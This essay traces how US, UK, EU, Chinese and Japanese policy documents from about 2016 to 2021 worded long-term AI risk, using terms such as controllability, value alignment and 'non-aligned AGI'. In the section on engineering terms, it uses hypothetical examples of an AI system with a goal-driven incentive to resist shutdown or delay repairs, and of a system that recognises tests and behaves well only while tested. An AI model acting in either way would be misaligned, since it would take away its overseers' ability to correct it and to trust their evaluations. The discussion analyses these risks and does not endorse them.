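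"Controllability" has no single meaning in Chinese AI policy. It refers mainly to the state's direction of AI in the 2017 plan and to human control of machines in the 2021 norms, while the 2019 principles allow either reading. Not every use is evidence of concern about runaway AI, but treating the word as only a euphemism for censorship or industrial policy overlooks the right to suspend a system. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that Chinese and foreign ideas of safe AI still diverge "in fundamental ways".

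The vocabulary has since become more practical. AI Safety in China reports that Xi Jinping has called for "technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates rules whose requirements include "controllable and trustworthy" AI. The rules apply to organisations that conduct AI research and other activities subject to ethics review.

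### The case for engineering terms

The best reason to use such terms is that people who disagree about the future of AI can still agree on what research is needed. Submissions to the White House consultation in 2016 are good evidence of this. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about the superintelligence in Bostrom's book, but it still wanted the government to fund a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". Bostrom's own institute asked for research on "interruptibility", to ensure that people could halt even a highly capable system in an emergency.

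The AAAI went further and argued that loss of control of AI was "no different from loss of control of other autonomous or semi-autonomous systems". It saw problems with speed and scale, since AI can make decisions faster and more widely than people can monitor them. It cited high-speed trading, where firms were already in an "arms race" to decide as quickly as possible, and suggested that the government consider limits on speed and scale in some settings. Although the AAAI was sceptical, this was a more definite proposal for regulation than any in the White House's passage on superintelligence.

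Engineering terms also avoid the confusion between capability and consciousness that affected the French discussion of strong AI. The US Chamber of Commerce told the White House that fears of rogue AI depended on the idea that machines could become sentient. The lift that stops serving the top floor does so because its goal is wrong, not because it is sentient. An engineer can find the mistake by comparing what the lift does with what the owner wanted.

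The National Science and Technology Council had told its task force to concentrate on areas where industry was unlikely to invest. A company has good commercial reasons to make a lift answer calls from every floor, but much weaker ones to study how a future system might keep its values after rewriting itself. If officials had to prove such systems were coming before funding the research, it might start too late. Writing only "may eventually" in a research plan lets them begin with a small programme and expand it if the systems improve.

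Engineering terms are also easier to turn into requirements than forecasts are, because a company can show an inspector that its system stops on command but cannot comply with a prediction. Japan's experts listed the measures without requiring them, and China's committee announced rights without setting penalties, but a regulator could have based rules on either.

### How the terms hide the size of the danger

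The objection is that a word which applies to every machine does not distinguish the most dangerous ones. A lift whose stop button has failed is uncontrollable, and so is an AI system that resists being shut down. A technician can turn off the lift's power, and the passengers are only delayed, but people might lose the ability to correct the AI system at all. An official who reads that both have a "controllability problem" has no reason to treat them differently.

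The lift example shows how a mistake in a system's goal could make the system hard to control. Suppose the programmer corrects the software so that it counts everyone who calls, including people who never board. Switching the lift off for repairs now makes its score worse, because calls go unanswered. An ordinary lift can do nothing about this, but a system with the same kind of goal, access to a network and the ability to plan would have a reason to delay the technician. Bostrom's institute described this problem as an algorithm's "incentive" to "resist human interference". Such a system would have more actions available than the lift, even though the mistake in its goal might be no larger.

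Tests can also prove less about a more capable system. If engineers observe n hours of operation without a dangerous failure, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. To show that it is below one in 100 million hours, they need about 300 million hours without a failure. Ten thousand identical lifts would accumulate that many hours in about three and a half years, and an AI developer could do it faster by running many copies of a system at once. But the calculation assumes that the system will behave after the test as it did during it, which is a safe assumption for a lift but not for a system that can recognise a test and has a reason to pass it.

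Andrew Critch of MIRI wrote in his submission that machine learning researchers often found it faster to build something and see what happened than to work out the result in advance. He thought this was useful at the time, but that nobody should approach "super-intelligent machines with the same try-it-and-see methodology". He wanted researchers to adopt the habits of computer security, where people spend much of their effort trying to break into their own systems, because an intelligent opponent will look for weaknesses that ordinary use does not reveal. Unlike lift maintenance, this kind of engineering assumes that the system may work against its designers' restrictions.

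The AAAI's claim that loss of control is "no different" in AI is therefore right about present systems. A trading program that acts too fast for its supervisors, for example, has much in common with other automated machinery. The claim is doubtful for future systems, because one that could anticipate its supervisors' next step would not have much in common with that machinery.

A warning from Preferred Networks supports the objection, although the company had the opposite worry. It considered AGI hypothetical and feared that discussions based on fiction would distract people from realistic risks. But it argued more generally that applying conclusions about one type of AI to another could cause people to overlook the risks they should be considering. The same argument applies to drawing conclusions about a self-improving system from software for typing Japanese.

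Defenders of engineering terms can answer that engineers already use the same word for risks of very different sizes. They use "safety" for both lifts and nuclear reactors, without implying that the two are equally dangerous. IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, has four levels of "safety integrity", which depend on how much risk the control system has to reduce. For equipment in continuous use, the strictest level allows about a thousandth as many dangerous failures as the weakest.

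This is a good defence of engineering, but it does not apply to the official texts. The word "safety" is informative in the standard because it comes with a level. The American task force set no level for its self-improving systems, and neither the Japanese principle nor the fifth Chinese one distinguishes between a minor failure of control and a catastrophic one. Officials could have made that distinction without a forecast, by asking for stronger evidence of control as a system gained more ways to act, whenever that happened.

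The American case is the most striking because the council had raised the possibility of human extinction in its policy report, but did not mention it in the accompanying research plan, where it asked for confinement and provably stable values. A programme manager who had only the plan would know which research to fund, but could not judge whether it deserved more money than making AI explain a medical diagnosis.

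## "Non-aligned AGI" as a risk a government said it took seriously

In September 2021, the British government said in a national strategy that it took the risk of non-aligned AGI seriously, borrowing the word "aligned" from researchers. This came closer to naming the danger than American, Japanese and Chinese officials had in their texts on controllability, which did not describe what would happen if people lost control of AI.

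The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) is a ten-year plan "to make Britain a global AI superpower". The Office for AI, a joint unit of the business and digital ministries, published it on 22 September. Both secretaries of state signed the forewords, and the digital secretary presented the plan to Parliament. Its statement about AGI therefore had the government's full authority, although it created no legal duty. Most of the plan concerns investment, skills, the spread of AI through the economy and regulation that favours innovation. The statement about AGI is on page 60 of 65, under the heading "AI risk, safety, and long-term development".

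### The wording of the sentence

The government writes that it takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", along with the "unforeseeable changes" that such a system "would" bring to Britain and the rest of the world. It states this concern as its own. In 2016 the White House had attributed the same fear to people who "have long speculated", and Delvaux had stated it directly, but only in draft text that her committee later cut.

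"Takes seriously" is weak wording for the risk it describes. Taking a risk seriously is an attitude, which outsiders cannot check, and a government could truthfully claim it after a single meeting.

AGI appears without a hedge such as "notional" or "hypothetical", but "would" makes the changes conditional on non-aligned AGI arriving, which the government did not predict. The only indication of time is the vague "long term", which in the strategy's summary of actions means the "next 12 months and beyond".

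The British government described the harm even more vaguely, as "unforeseeable changes". The phrase recalls Vinge's singularity, after which nobody can predict events, but unforeseeable changes can also be welcome, and only the word "risk" shows that these might not be. The White House had mentioned extinction without endorsing the idea. The British government accepted the risk as its own concern but did not mention extinction or loss of control.

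This vagueness is understandable, since nobody in 2021 could say what a machine more capable than people would do. But a government could still foresee that people might be unable to correct such a machine, and an official who read only the government's sentence would not learn that this was the problem.

The next sentence covers concerns that "must be considered here and now", from deepfakes to attacks on critical infrastructure. It begins "There are also", which presents these dangers as additions to the distant one. Unlike the first sentence, it states a duty, with the word "must", but doesn't say who has to carry it out.

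Two sentences later, the government distinguishes "bad actors using AI" from "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself". This is roughly the difference between misuse and loss of control. UNICRI's account of its 2015 briefing had covered only misuse.

### The hedges forty pages earlier

The government had hedged more in an earlier passage about AGI, titled "The longer term", on page 17. It began with the history of failed forecasts, in which the promised results had "perpetually remained 'about 20 years away'". It acknowledged that AGI "may seem like a science fiction concept", but said that concern about "non-human-aligned systems" was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field".

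On page 17, the government wrote that its "first focus" was on systems that already existed. But it also took "the firm stance" that it was critical to watch the technology, "to take seriously the possibility of AGI" and to direct AI "in a peaceful, human-aligned direction". On page 60, it said it took seriously a risk, rather than a possibility. The page 17 passage also refers to "extreme risks that could be made real with AGI", the closest either passage comes to mentioning a catastrophe from AGI.

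In the web version of the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), the words "existential risk" appear only in a footnote. The note, on "non-human-aligned systems", cites a 2016 *Technology Review* article titled *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. The next note cites Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). These references contain the argument about existential risk that the government left out of its own text.

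The passage has two weaknesses. The government did not define AGI there or in the later section, although its references to "full AGI" and "more general AI" suggest that it thought of generality as a matter of degree. It also said that AI could change the world "long before any system 'wakes up'". The point about timing is sensible, but "wakes up" confuses capability with consciousness, as the French report had.

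### "Non-aligned" and "misaligned"

Researchers usually write "misaligned" or "unaligned". "Misaligned" suggests that a system has the wrong goals, perhaps because an attempt to align it failed, while "unaligned" can also mean that nobody has tried. "Non-aligned" covers both cases. The difference is small, and the drafters may not have thought it important.

One drawback of the unusual form "non-aligned" is that diplomats already used it for something else. Seven months earlier, in its reply to the House of Lords on AI, the UK Government had used the word only for the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of states outside the major power blocs. The reply listed the movement's definition of autonomous weapons beside those of the United States and France. An official who knew the word from foreign policy might think a non-aligned AGI was one that belonged to neither the United States nor China.

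The sentence also does not specify whom the AGI should be aligned with. Suppose a dictatorship builds an AGI that does exactly what its rulers want. Many researchers would call it aligned with its rulers and treat the danger as misuse. The government's earlier phrase, "human-aligned", could also describe this AGI, because the rulers are human. It is therefore unclear whether this case falls under the risk of "non-aligned AGI" or the risk from "bad actors".

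### What the government promised to do

The government attached several commitments to the declaration. The strategy lists ten actions for governing AI, and the last two concern long-term and catastrophic risks. Three further commitments appear in the same section or in the summary of actions.

| Promise | Who would carry it out | When |
|---|---|---|
| Action 9: "accurately assess long term AI safety and risks" | The Office for AI, coordinating other departments | No date |
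| Action 10: understand how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks" | Not specified, but working with security and defence bodies and "leading researchers" | "next 12 months and beyond" |
| Treat "narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue" | Central government and "the national security apparatus" | No date |
| Monitor AI progress in a "more precise and timely" way | The government | No date |
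| Set up horizon scanning to increase awareness of AI safety | Not specified | Within 6 months, or 6 to 12 in the web version |

These are promises to find things out. That was a reasonable start, because nobody knew how to align an AGI, so a promise to prevent a non-aligned one would have been empty. These promises also went further than the White House had in 2016, when it thought long-term fears should have little effect on current policy. But the British government, like the White House with its milestones, did not say what it would do if the findings were alarming.

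Action 9 is less demanding than it first appears. The government gave two examples, "evaluating technical expertise in government and the value of research infrastructure". Both concern its ability to study the risk, and officials could finish them without examining any AI systems. The word "accurately" is also hard to reconcile with changes that the government had just called unforeseeable, unless officials were to assess how fast AI was advancing and how well people could control it. They could do that without predicting the outcome.

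Action 10 has two versions. In the full list, officials are to learn how to "anticipate and prevent" catastrophic risks. In the summary at the front, they are to learn which public sector actions "can safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks". Mitigation is a lower standard than prevention, and the summary adds advancing AI as a second aim. Neither version mentions AGI, so a department could carry out action 10 by studying how attackers might use existing AI against the electricity grid.

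The phrase "top-level security issue" is a weaker promise than it sounds, because the government's introduction had already called AI in general "a top-level economic, security, health and wellbeing priority". The phrase "narrow and more general AI" is more useful because "more general" sets no threshold, so a security official could begin with the next system that did several jobs instead of one. Under the White House's definition, general AI had to match people at every mental task, so officials could put off thinking about it until AI could do them all.

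Other promises in the section are less closely related to AGI. The government said it would use its powers under the National Security and Investment Act against "a small number of potentially concerning actors". It also expected a research programme's "emphasis on AI theory" to support safety, but did not explain how.

The government attached no budget to any of these promises. It also planned to invest in AI to "greatly increase the type, frequency and scale of AI discoveries" in Britain. As with the White House's plans, faster progress could leave less time for safety, but the government did not mention this conflict in either passage on AGI.

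### Where the sentence came from

The strategy grew out of the *AI Roadmap*, published in January 2021 by the UK AI Council, an independent committee of experts. The council made 16 recommendations, called for a national strategy and urged "planning for the next 10-50 years". It thanked outside contributors including Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, but the roadmap did not mention AGI or catastrophic risk. The council wanted research into "safe, ethical, explainable and reproducible AI", mainly so that more industries could use it, and hoped that better education would protect the public from "misplaced fear". It used the phrase "not well aligned to the UK interest" to describe foreign powers.

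In its February reply to the Lords, the government added only that ministers were considering the council's proposal for a strategy. Some of the later vocabulary came from the Integrated Review of March 2021, which covered security, defence, development and foreign policy. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) called the review "surprisingly light on AI" but welcomed its attention to "low-probability, catastrophic-impact threats". The review also announced new teams to scan the horizon for developments in science and technology. By March, the government was writing about catastrophes and horizon scanning, but it had not yet connected them with AGI.

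The Covid-19 pandemic had made such threats easier to take seriously. *Future Proof* recounts that the most recent National Risk Register had estimated that an emerging infectious disease other than influenza could cause "up to 100 fatalities". The pandemic gave ministers good reason to distrust low official estimates of unfamiliar risks.

*Future Proof*, published by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in June 2021, contains the closest known match to the sentence. The centre is a British think tank that works on extreme risks, which it defines as global catastrophes and threats to humanity's survival. The report describes human-level AI that is "not aligned with the objectives and values of humans" as an extreme risk, and urges the government to include such risks in its "upcoming AI strategy".

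Several of its proposals also resemble what the government promised three months later. Ord and colleagues wanted officials to track AI progress, at £600,000 a year, and to bring more technical experts into government, at £1.5 million a year. They also proposed free computing power for safety research and other socially beneficial work, at £35 million a year. The government promised to monitor progress and to evaluate research infrastructure and its own technical expertise. It did not adopt the proposed spending figures, and its section on AI risk has no equivalent of their proposal to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons.

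The resemblance makes it likely that *Future Proof* influenced the strategy, but doesn't prove it. The strategy's footnotes do not cite *Future Proof*, and its drafters could have found the same ideas in Russell's book or heard them from researchers. The sentence had no precedent in the council's Roadmap or the reply to the Lords, so somebody added the idea between February and September.

### Who wrote it

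The strategy has no named author. The UK AI Council's *AI Council Meeting Minutes 18 May 2021* (2021) shows that the deputy head of the Office for AI, who was responsible for strategy, presented its "emerging themes" to the council. Council members had led round-table discussions for the government, and a survey of people working in AI was to follow. Those present included Lila Ibrahim of DeepMind and, as an observer, Logan Graham of the data science team at 10 Downing Street. The minutes record no discussion of AGI.

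According to a CV submitted for a hearing of the US House of Representatives, Graham "conceived of and wrote the UK National AI Strategy" while a special adviser to the Prime Minister from July 2020 to July 2022 (Graham, 2025). It is not known who wrote the sentence on AGI. Graham had recently finished an Oxford doctorate on machine learning, later led the team at Anthropic that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and could well have written it. But people describe their achievements generously in a CV, the Office for AI had its own staff working on the strategy, and Graham does not mention the passage on AGI.

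### A breakthrough or one sentence

In a joint statement, Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studied existential risk at research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, described the attention to longer-term challenges as "particularly pleasing" and credited the government with "a leadership position". Neither was a neutral judge, since Ord had been a lead author of *Future Proof* and both offered their institutes' help with the work the government had promised. They also said that the government "must now back up these commitments with required funding" in the coming Spending Review.

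Others saw the strategy as a plan for economic growth. AIhub's *UK launches National AI Strategy* (2021), a news report from the day the strategy was published, opens with resilience, productivity and innovation. A University of Birmingham commentary called the strategy "reassuringly familiar" and traced it to a 2017 report on growing the British AI industry.

The text supports both readings. The strategy's three stated goals are more discoveries, the greatest possible growth from AI, and a trusted, "pro-innovation" system of governance, and none of them concerns AGI. But "one sentence in a growth plan" understates what the government wrote, because it also set out a position on AGI on page 17 and promised further work. The strategy was a breakthrough in that a national government adopted the concern as its own in a document it laid before Parliament.

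The government had left its general approach to emerging technologies to a National Resilience Strategy. It was still consulting on that strategy, so those who wanted more could try to influence the details. Five days after the AI strategy appeared, Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) sent the Cabinet Office *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* as evidence for the resilience strategy.

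## Which terms came from researchers, from fiction and from official caution

The British phrase "non-aligned AGI" probably came from researchers, but the only evidence is that two texts resemble each other. Officials seldom record where they found a word, so anyone tracing these terms has to decide what counts as proof.

The best evidence that a term came from researchers is a citation, or an earlier submission that used the same words. Evidence that it came from fiction is a named story or a recognisable image from one. Evidence of official caution is a change between two drafts, which shows what officials took out. All of this evidence can mislead, because officials may cite a paper they have not read, mention a novel only to enliven an opening paragraph, or cut a sentence because it was too long.

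In September 2023, just after the period covered here, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen spoke to the European Parliament of the "risk of extinction from AI". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) point out that she was repeating the words of a statement that the Center for AI Safety had organised earlier that year. Such repetition is strong evidence of where a term came from. The only case as clear from before 2023 is California's word-for-word copy of the Asilomar principles.

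### Footnotes and submissions in Washington

The 2016 US research plan is the closest to a documented case of a government borrowing terms from researchers. A task force wrote its safety chapter for NITRD, the federal programme for computing research. The chapter lists "long-term AI safety and value-alignment" among the areas that need more investment, and a footnote to that list names four works. One is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the paper about the cleaning robot that disables its own vision. Another is *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. The others are an article by two computer scientists on the rise of concerns about AI, and *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a survey of proposals for preventing a disaster.

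The footnote shows where the task force found the subject, but not necessarily where it found each word. The later paragraph on self-improving systems, which contains most of the specialised terms, has no footnote. The survey is by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, but the task force lists them as "K. S.; R. Yampolsky" and gives a full date where the other entries have only a year. Somebody may have pasted the entry from another list of references without reading the survey.

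Even so, the task force's plan asked for "confinement strategies", a term close to the "AI confinement problem" in a 2012 paper by Yampolskiy, who co-wrote that survey. The task force could also have taken the word from computer security researchers, who had used "confinement" since the 1970s for keeping a program from leaking information.

The task force used only some of the researchers' vocabulary. It cited a paper with "catastrophic" in the title but did not use the word in the chapter's own text. This looks like caution, but without an earlier draft nobody can tell whether the drafters removed the word or never considered it.

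In its chapter on ethics, the task force also quotes the Future of Life Institute's open letter on AI. The footnote gives the same title as the paper by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, so the two sources are largely the same. The quotation is about deciding "what good behavior means in each application domain", which applies to a hiring program as much as to a superintelligence.

Responses to the White House consultation are a second way to trace the words. The White House (2016) received 161 responses from individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and companies. According to NSTC, officials published them on 6 September, five weeks before the research plan appeared.

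"Value alignment" was already common in these responses. In the excerpts MIRI collected, GoodAI, a company trying to build AGI, called value alignment "one of the important aspects of AI safety". Andrew Critch and the Future of Life Institute also used the term or a close variant. Even the AAAI, which doubted that superintelligence was realistic, wanted AI to follow "values aligned with prospective human users and society". People who disagreed about superintelligence could all use this vocabulary, so officials could safely adopt it.

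The match for "value learning" is closer. Bostrom's institute used the term in its submission, and the task force used it for the same kind of research in the plan.

The task force did not adopt MIRI's own vocabulary. MIRI's submission divided safety research into "value specification", "high reliability" and "error tolerance", but none of these became a heading in the safety chapter. This suggests that the task force drew on terms many researchers shared rather than following one organisation.

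One sentence nevertheless closely resembles MIRI's. MIRI warned that "the programmed goals may not match the intended goals", and the task force wrote that the programmed goals "may not match the goals that were intended by the programmer". The similar wording suggests that the task force borrowed from MIRI, but its sentence belongs to a list of safety problems for which it cites a Defense Department presentation on autonomous systems from March 2015, more than a year before the consultation. The task force may have used both sources, or the presentation may already have contained the idea.

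Researchers also took words from officials. In June 2016, the White House held a workshop on "Safety and Control for AI", and MIRI then used "safety and control" in the headings of its submission. A phrase that appears in both a submission and a government document shows that the two groups were in contact, but not who used it first.

Researchers also supplied some of the scepticism. The AI group of a professional society, the Association for Computing Machinery, blamed public fear on science fiction and "celebrity non-experts". The think tank Niskanen Center asked officials not to frame AI "in alarming terms". A month later, the White House attributed the fear of superintelligence to science fiction and industry leaders. Its caution may therefore have come partly from the experts it had consulted.

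### Frankenstein, Asimov and the Terminator

Members of the public referred to fiction in the same consultation. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reproduces their replies. One person asked, "Haven't any of you seen Terminator?" Another recommended that film and *WarGames*. A third wrote only "Use Clarke's three laws!", presumably meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, since Arthur C. Clarke's laws are about prediction and technology.

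None of these titles appears in the safety chapter of NSTC's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), but officials wrote in its covering letter that intelligent computers "have long been a subject of science fiction" and then described AI's effects on daily life. The reference to fiction made AI seem to have arrived, while similar words in the policy report of the same week made human extinction seem far-fetched.

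The first recital of the European Parliament's 2017 resolution mentions Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and "the robot of Karel Čapek, who coined the word". "Robot" is the clearest case of an official noun that came from fiction. Čapek introduced it in a 1920 play in which the robots rise up and destroy humanity, but officials could use the word without sharing that fear. The Czech government's AI strategy presents the word as part of the national heritage, according to *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026).

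Recital T of the same resolution treats Asimov's fictional laws as addressed to "the designers, producers and operators of robots", because the laws cannot be converted into machine code. The draft had applied this reading only until robots became self-aware, "if ever". The committee removed that condition, the most speculative part of the recital, but kept the laws. A footnote quotes them, including the one that forbids a robot to harm humanity, although the members had cut their own warning about the survival of the species.

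In *European civil law rules in robotics*, the study the committee had commissioned, the French legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans criticised this use of fiction. She pointed out that Asimov had deliberately made his laws vague to make his plots more interesting. He had also written them for robots, so she thought it a misreading to apply them to people. She believed that supporters of legal personality for robots had taken "a fanciful vision of the robot" from novels and films.

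Nevejans also objected to the term "smart robot". Engineers use it for machines with modest abilities, and an international standard gives the example of a legged robot that can walk over uneven ground. But she feared that Europeans who had grown up with stories like the Golem would imagine a conscious, almost human machine. She thought some would be frightened, and others would buy a robot and be disappointed. She contrasted this with Japan, where the comic-book hero Astro Boy had given robots a friendly image.

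However, she did not object to naming a danger to humanity. She wrote that warnings from Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had revived old fears "not without justification", and that the draft's point about keeping control of our creations was "worth reiterating". She also wanted strict regulation of research that might make robots conscious, because she thought such machines, being faster, cleverer and almost immortal, might replace humanity through natural selection. This argument is itself close to science fiction, and it makes the danger depend on consciousness, although a machine could be dangerous without being conscious.

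Nevejans finished the study in October 2016, the month in which members tabled their amendments. It had little influence on them, if any. Although Nevejans criticised the use of fiction, the resolution retains "smart robot", Asimov's laws and the proposal to consider electronic persons. Members also removed the warning that she supported.

Researchers who rejected Hollywood's version of the danger still used much older stories. MIRI told the White House that researchers' worries bore "little relation" to films in which machines become conscious and rebel. It also quoted Russell, who compared the problem to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

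Russell's explanation does not depend on the stories. Suppose a machine can change many features of the world, but its goal depends on only some of them. The machine loses nothing by changing the others, so it will often push them to extreme values if this improves its score even slightly. Midas, for example, asked for gold but did not ask that his food stay edible. The American task force called the same kind of error "goal misspecification", without mentioning Midas.

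In September 2019, Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would mean helpful robots caring for an ageing population or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". The joke gave the public a memorable image of extinction from fiction, but it didn't explain why extinction might happen or what officials could do about it. Two years later, his government's AI strategy acknowledged that AGI might seem like science fiction, but described the risk in researchers' language.

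Fiction can affect what a term means even if researchers supplied it. The Institute for Law & AI notes that courts in many countries interpret legal terms by their "ordinary meaning", which may differ from what experts intend. Few people learn what a superintelligence is from Bostrom's definition. If a legislature put the word in a statute without defining it, a judge might have to use a meaning shaped partly by films.

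### What officials changed between drafts

Official caution is easiest to see where both an early and a late version of a document are public, as with the European Parliament's robotics resolution and the ethics guidelines of the High-Level Expert Group on AI. The European Commission appointed the group's 52 members from universities, companies and civil society to advise it, so the guidelines were not binding.

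The members' draft of December 2018 listed "critical concerns" including covert AI systems, the scoring of citizens, autonomous weapons and, last, "potential longer-term concerns". According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2019), the examples of longer-term concerns were artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and "unsupervised recursively self-improving artificial general intelligence". Few official texts of the period described the danger as precisely as this last example, which combines Good's idea of machines that improve themselves with Goertzel's term "artificial general intelligence".

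The members wrote that they "did not reach agreement" on how far the listed areas raised concerns. This disagreement covered the whole list, so it does not show that AGI was the main point of dispute. The members asked the public for comments, and the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) records more than 500.

In the final text of April 2019, the group kept the longer-term concerns but moved the examples to a footnote. The footnote no longer describes AGI as unsupervised or self-improving, but it adds superintelligence and "transformative AI", a term for AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. It says that some people see these as long-term concerns, while many others consider them unrealistic. The final text therefore uses more names for advanced AI than the draft but says less about why it might be dangerous.

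Caution changed one noun. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, wrote in a German newspaper that he had worked on a list of "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. He recalled that industry representatives insisted on removing the phrase, and that the published draft used "critical concerns" instead. The change turned prohibitions into matters for attention. This is the account of one member who was unhappy with the result, but the published heading is consistent with it.

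Words can also disappear when officials combine several lists of principles. The expert group took its five ethical principles from AI4People, a project that had condensed dozens of principles from earlier documents, including the Asilomar list. Four of the five originated in medical ethics. None directly matches the Asilomar principle on superintelligence. The closest is the principle of autonomy, which requires freedom from "subordination to, or coercion by, AI systems". A summary of what many lists had in common would naturally omit superintelligence, without anyone having to decide to remove it.

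### Human-like definitions and public fear

Officials may also have been receptive to terms such as general AI and strong AI because they already defined AI by comparison with people. The main evidence comes from *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019), which sorts definitions by whether they compare machines with humans or with an ideal standard, such as achieving a given goal. For example, "making computers do things that require intelligence when done by humans" is a human-like definition.

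Krafft and colleagues surveyed 98 AI researchers in one study and 86 in another. In the first, only 18 researchers wrote their own definition of AI, and 72 per cent of these used the ideal type. In the second, 65 per cent chose an ideal definition from a set of examples. Krafft and colleagues also analysed 40 English-language policy documents from 2017 to 2019. Fifteen contained no definition, and 57 per cent of the definitions in the others were human-like.

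Krafft and colleagues did not survey policymakers, and companies and campaign groups wrote some of the documents they studied, so their evidence does not fully support the usual summary that policymakers prefer to define AI by its likeness to humans. The two people who classified the researchers' 18 definitions at first agreed on only 56 per cent of them, but a simple word count supports the overall result, with "human" appearing in 62 per cent of the policy definitions and 28 per cent of the researchers'. The European Commission was among the exceptions, and the study used its definition as the example of defining AI by ideal behaviour.

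Krafft and colleagues worried that defining AI by comparison with humans would shift regulators' attention from existing machines to hypothetical ones. In their first survey, 42 per cent of researchers thought existential threats were relevant to AI, compared with 82 per cent for economic inequality and 83 per cent for oppression and discrimination. But the study does not show that such definitions make officials worry more about extinction. The German government defined strong AI by comparison with humans but left it out of its plans.

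Comparing machines with people also does not show that a term came from fiction or from officials. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that ideas of AI as human-like were common there too. Many of the papers referred to Alan Turing's test, in which a machine imitates a person in conversation. Others linked the loss of control to consciousness or self-awareness. The reviewers searched for terms such as "human extinction" and "rogue AI", which made them likely to find the more dramatic papers, so their results do not describe AI research as a whole. But the results show that an official could have found the idea of a conscious, rebellious machine in an academic journal rather than a film.

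Public fear gave officials a reason to be cautious. Bucher and colleagues analysed 22 European AI strategies from 2017 to 2020, interviewed three policy experts and observed three drafting committees. One adviser complained that media "hysteria" about AI had grown "to the point of unbearableness". The remark is rare direct testimony about motive, and it suggests that some strategies avoided frightening words to calm people.

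The same governments were willing to use fear for other purposes. Bucher and colleagues found that the strategies repeatedly set fear against hope to make action seem urgent. In many of their examples, the fear is of falling behind other countries. The Belgian strategy, for instance, promises that AI "can set us free" and then warns that Belgium is "at risk of falling behind". This fear supports spending more on AI, so governments that wanted to promote AI had a reason to use it. They also had a reason to avoid raising fears of losing control, which might support slowing down.

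### Terms with more than one origin

"Singularity" is the clearest example of a term with mixed origins, because Vinge, who gave it its meaning, was both a mathematician and a science fiction novelist. The US congressional committee cited Kurzweil's non-fiction book, so the term reached Congress as a technological forecast.

Superintelligence was also associated with science fiction from the start. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, reminded the White House that Good had estimated the economic value of an ultraintelligent machine at a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes. Good added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might do harm on the same scale, and insisted that his remarks deserved attention "outside science fiction". By 2016, the term was so common that a member of the public with no stated affiliation warned the White House about "super intelligence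 in hands of a few". Its appearance in an official text is therefore weak evidence that the author had read Bostrom.

"Loss of control" is the hardest term to trace. Delvaux's draft spoke of humanity's capacity "to control its own creation", which recalls the Frankenstein story in the same document. Nevejans similarly wrote that authors had retold the Golem legend to show what happens if people lose control of their creations. But Wiener had discussed the problem as a scientist, and the AAAI used the exact phrase "loss of control" for ordinary automated systems. A drafter could have taken it from any of these sources, or from everyday English.

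Out of caution, officials mostly added qualifiers, such as "notional", "potential" and "long-term". Caution also influenced which of the researchers' nouns they used, and they sometimes replaced a strong noun with a weaker one, as when they changed "red lines" to "critical concerns".

The table below shows how strong the evidence is for how each term entered official texts, since the first uses of most of the terms are better documented. The evidence is strong if officials cited or copied a source, moderate if the wording matches and they probably had access to the source, and weak if there is only a general resemblance.

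| Term | Origin | Route into official texts | Evidence for the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI, AGI | Researchers: Gubrud, then Goertzel and Legg | Expert workshops and the White House consultation | Moderate |
| Strong AI | Philosophy: Searle, with a later change of meaning | French rapporteurs discussed Searle; the German route is unknown | Strong in France, weak in Germany |
| Superintelligence | Researchers: Good's idea, Bostrom's definition | The Asilomar principles in California; the consultation in Washington | Strong in California, moderate in Washington |
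| The singularity | Mixed: Vinge, a mathematician and novelist | Kurzweil's book, which the congressional committee cited | Strong |
| Loss of control | Mixed: everyday English, old stories and Wiener | Several possible routes into Delvaux's draft | Weak |
| Controllability | Engineering; in China, also industrial policy | Advisory experts in Japan and China | Moderate |
| Value alignment | Researchers, above all Russell | Footnotes in the US research plan and matching submissions | Strong |
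| Non-aligned AGI | Researchers' terms in an unusual form | Probably *Future Proof*, three months before the UK strategy | Moderate |
| "Robot" | Fiction: Čapek's play | The European Parliament credited Čapek by name | Strong |
| "Potential", "long-term" and similar qualifiers | Official caution, with some help from sceptical researchers | Changes between drafts in the European Parliament; elsewhere, often no public draft | Strong in the Parliament, weak elsewhere |

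## How far the wording shows that governments took the risk seriously

Readers can disagree about whether a term such as "non-aligned AGI" in a national strategy shows that a government was worried. Some take it as evidence of worry because officials clear every line of the strategy and a minister may have to defend it. Others object that a government can use the term without acting on the risk, and that a worried government spends money, hires staff and imposes duties.

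Both can weigh the evidence by the same rule. A statement is good evidence of concern if a worried government is much more likely to make it than an unworried one. In terms of odds,

odds after the statement = odds before × P(statement | worried) / P(statement | unworried).

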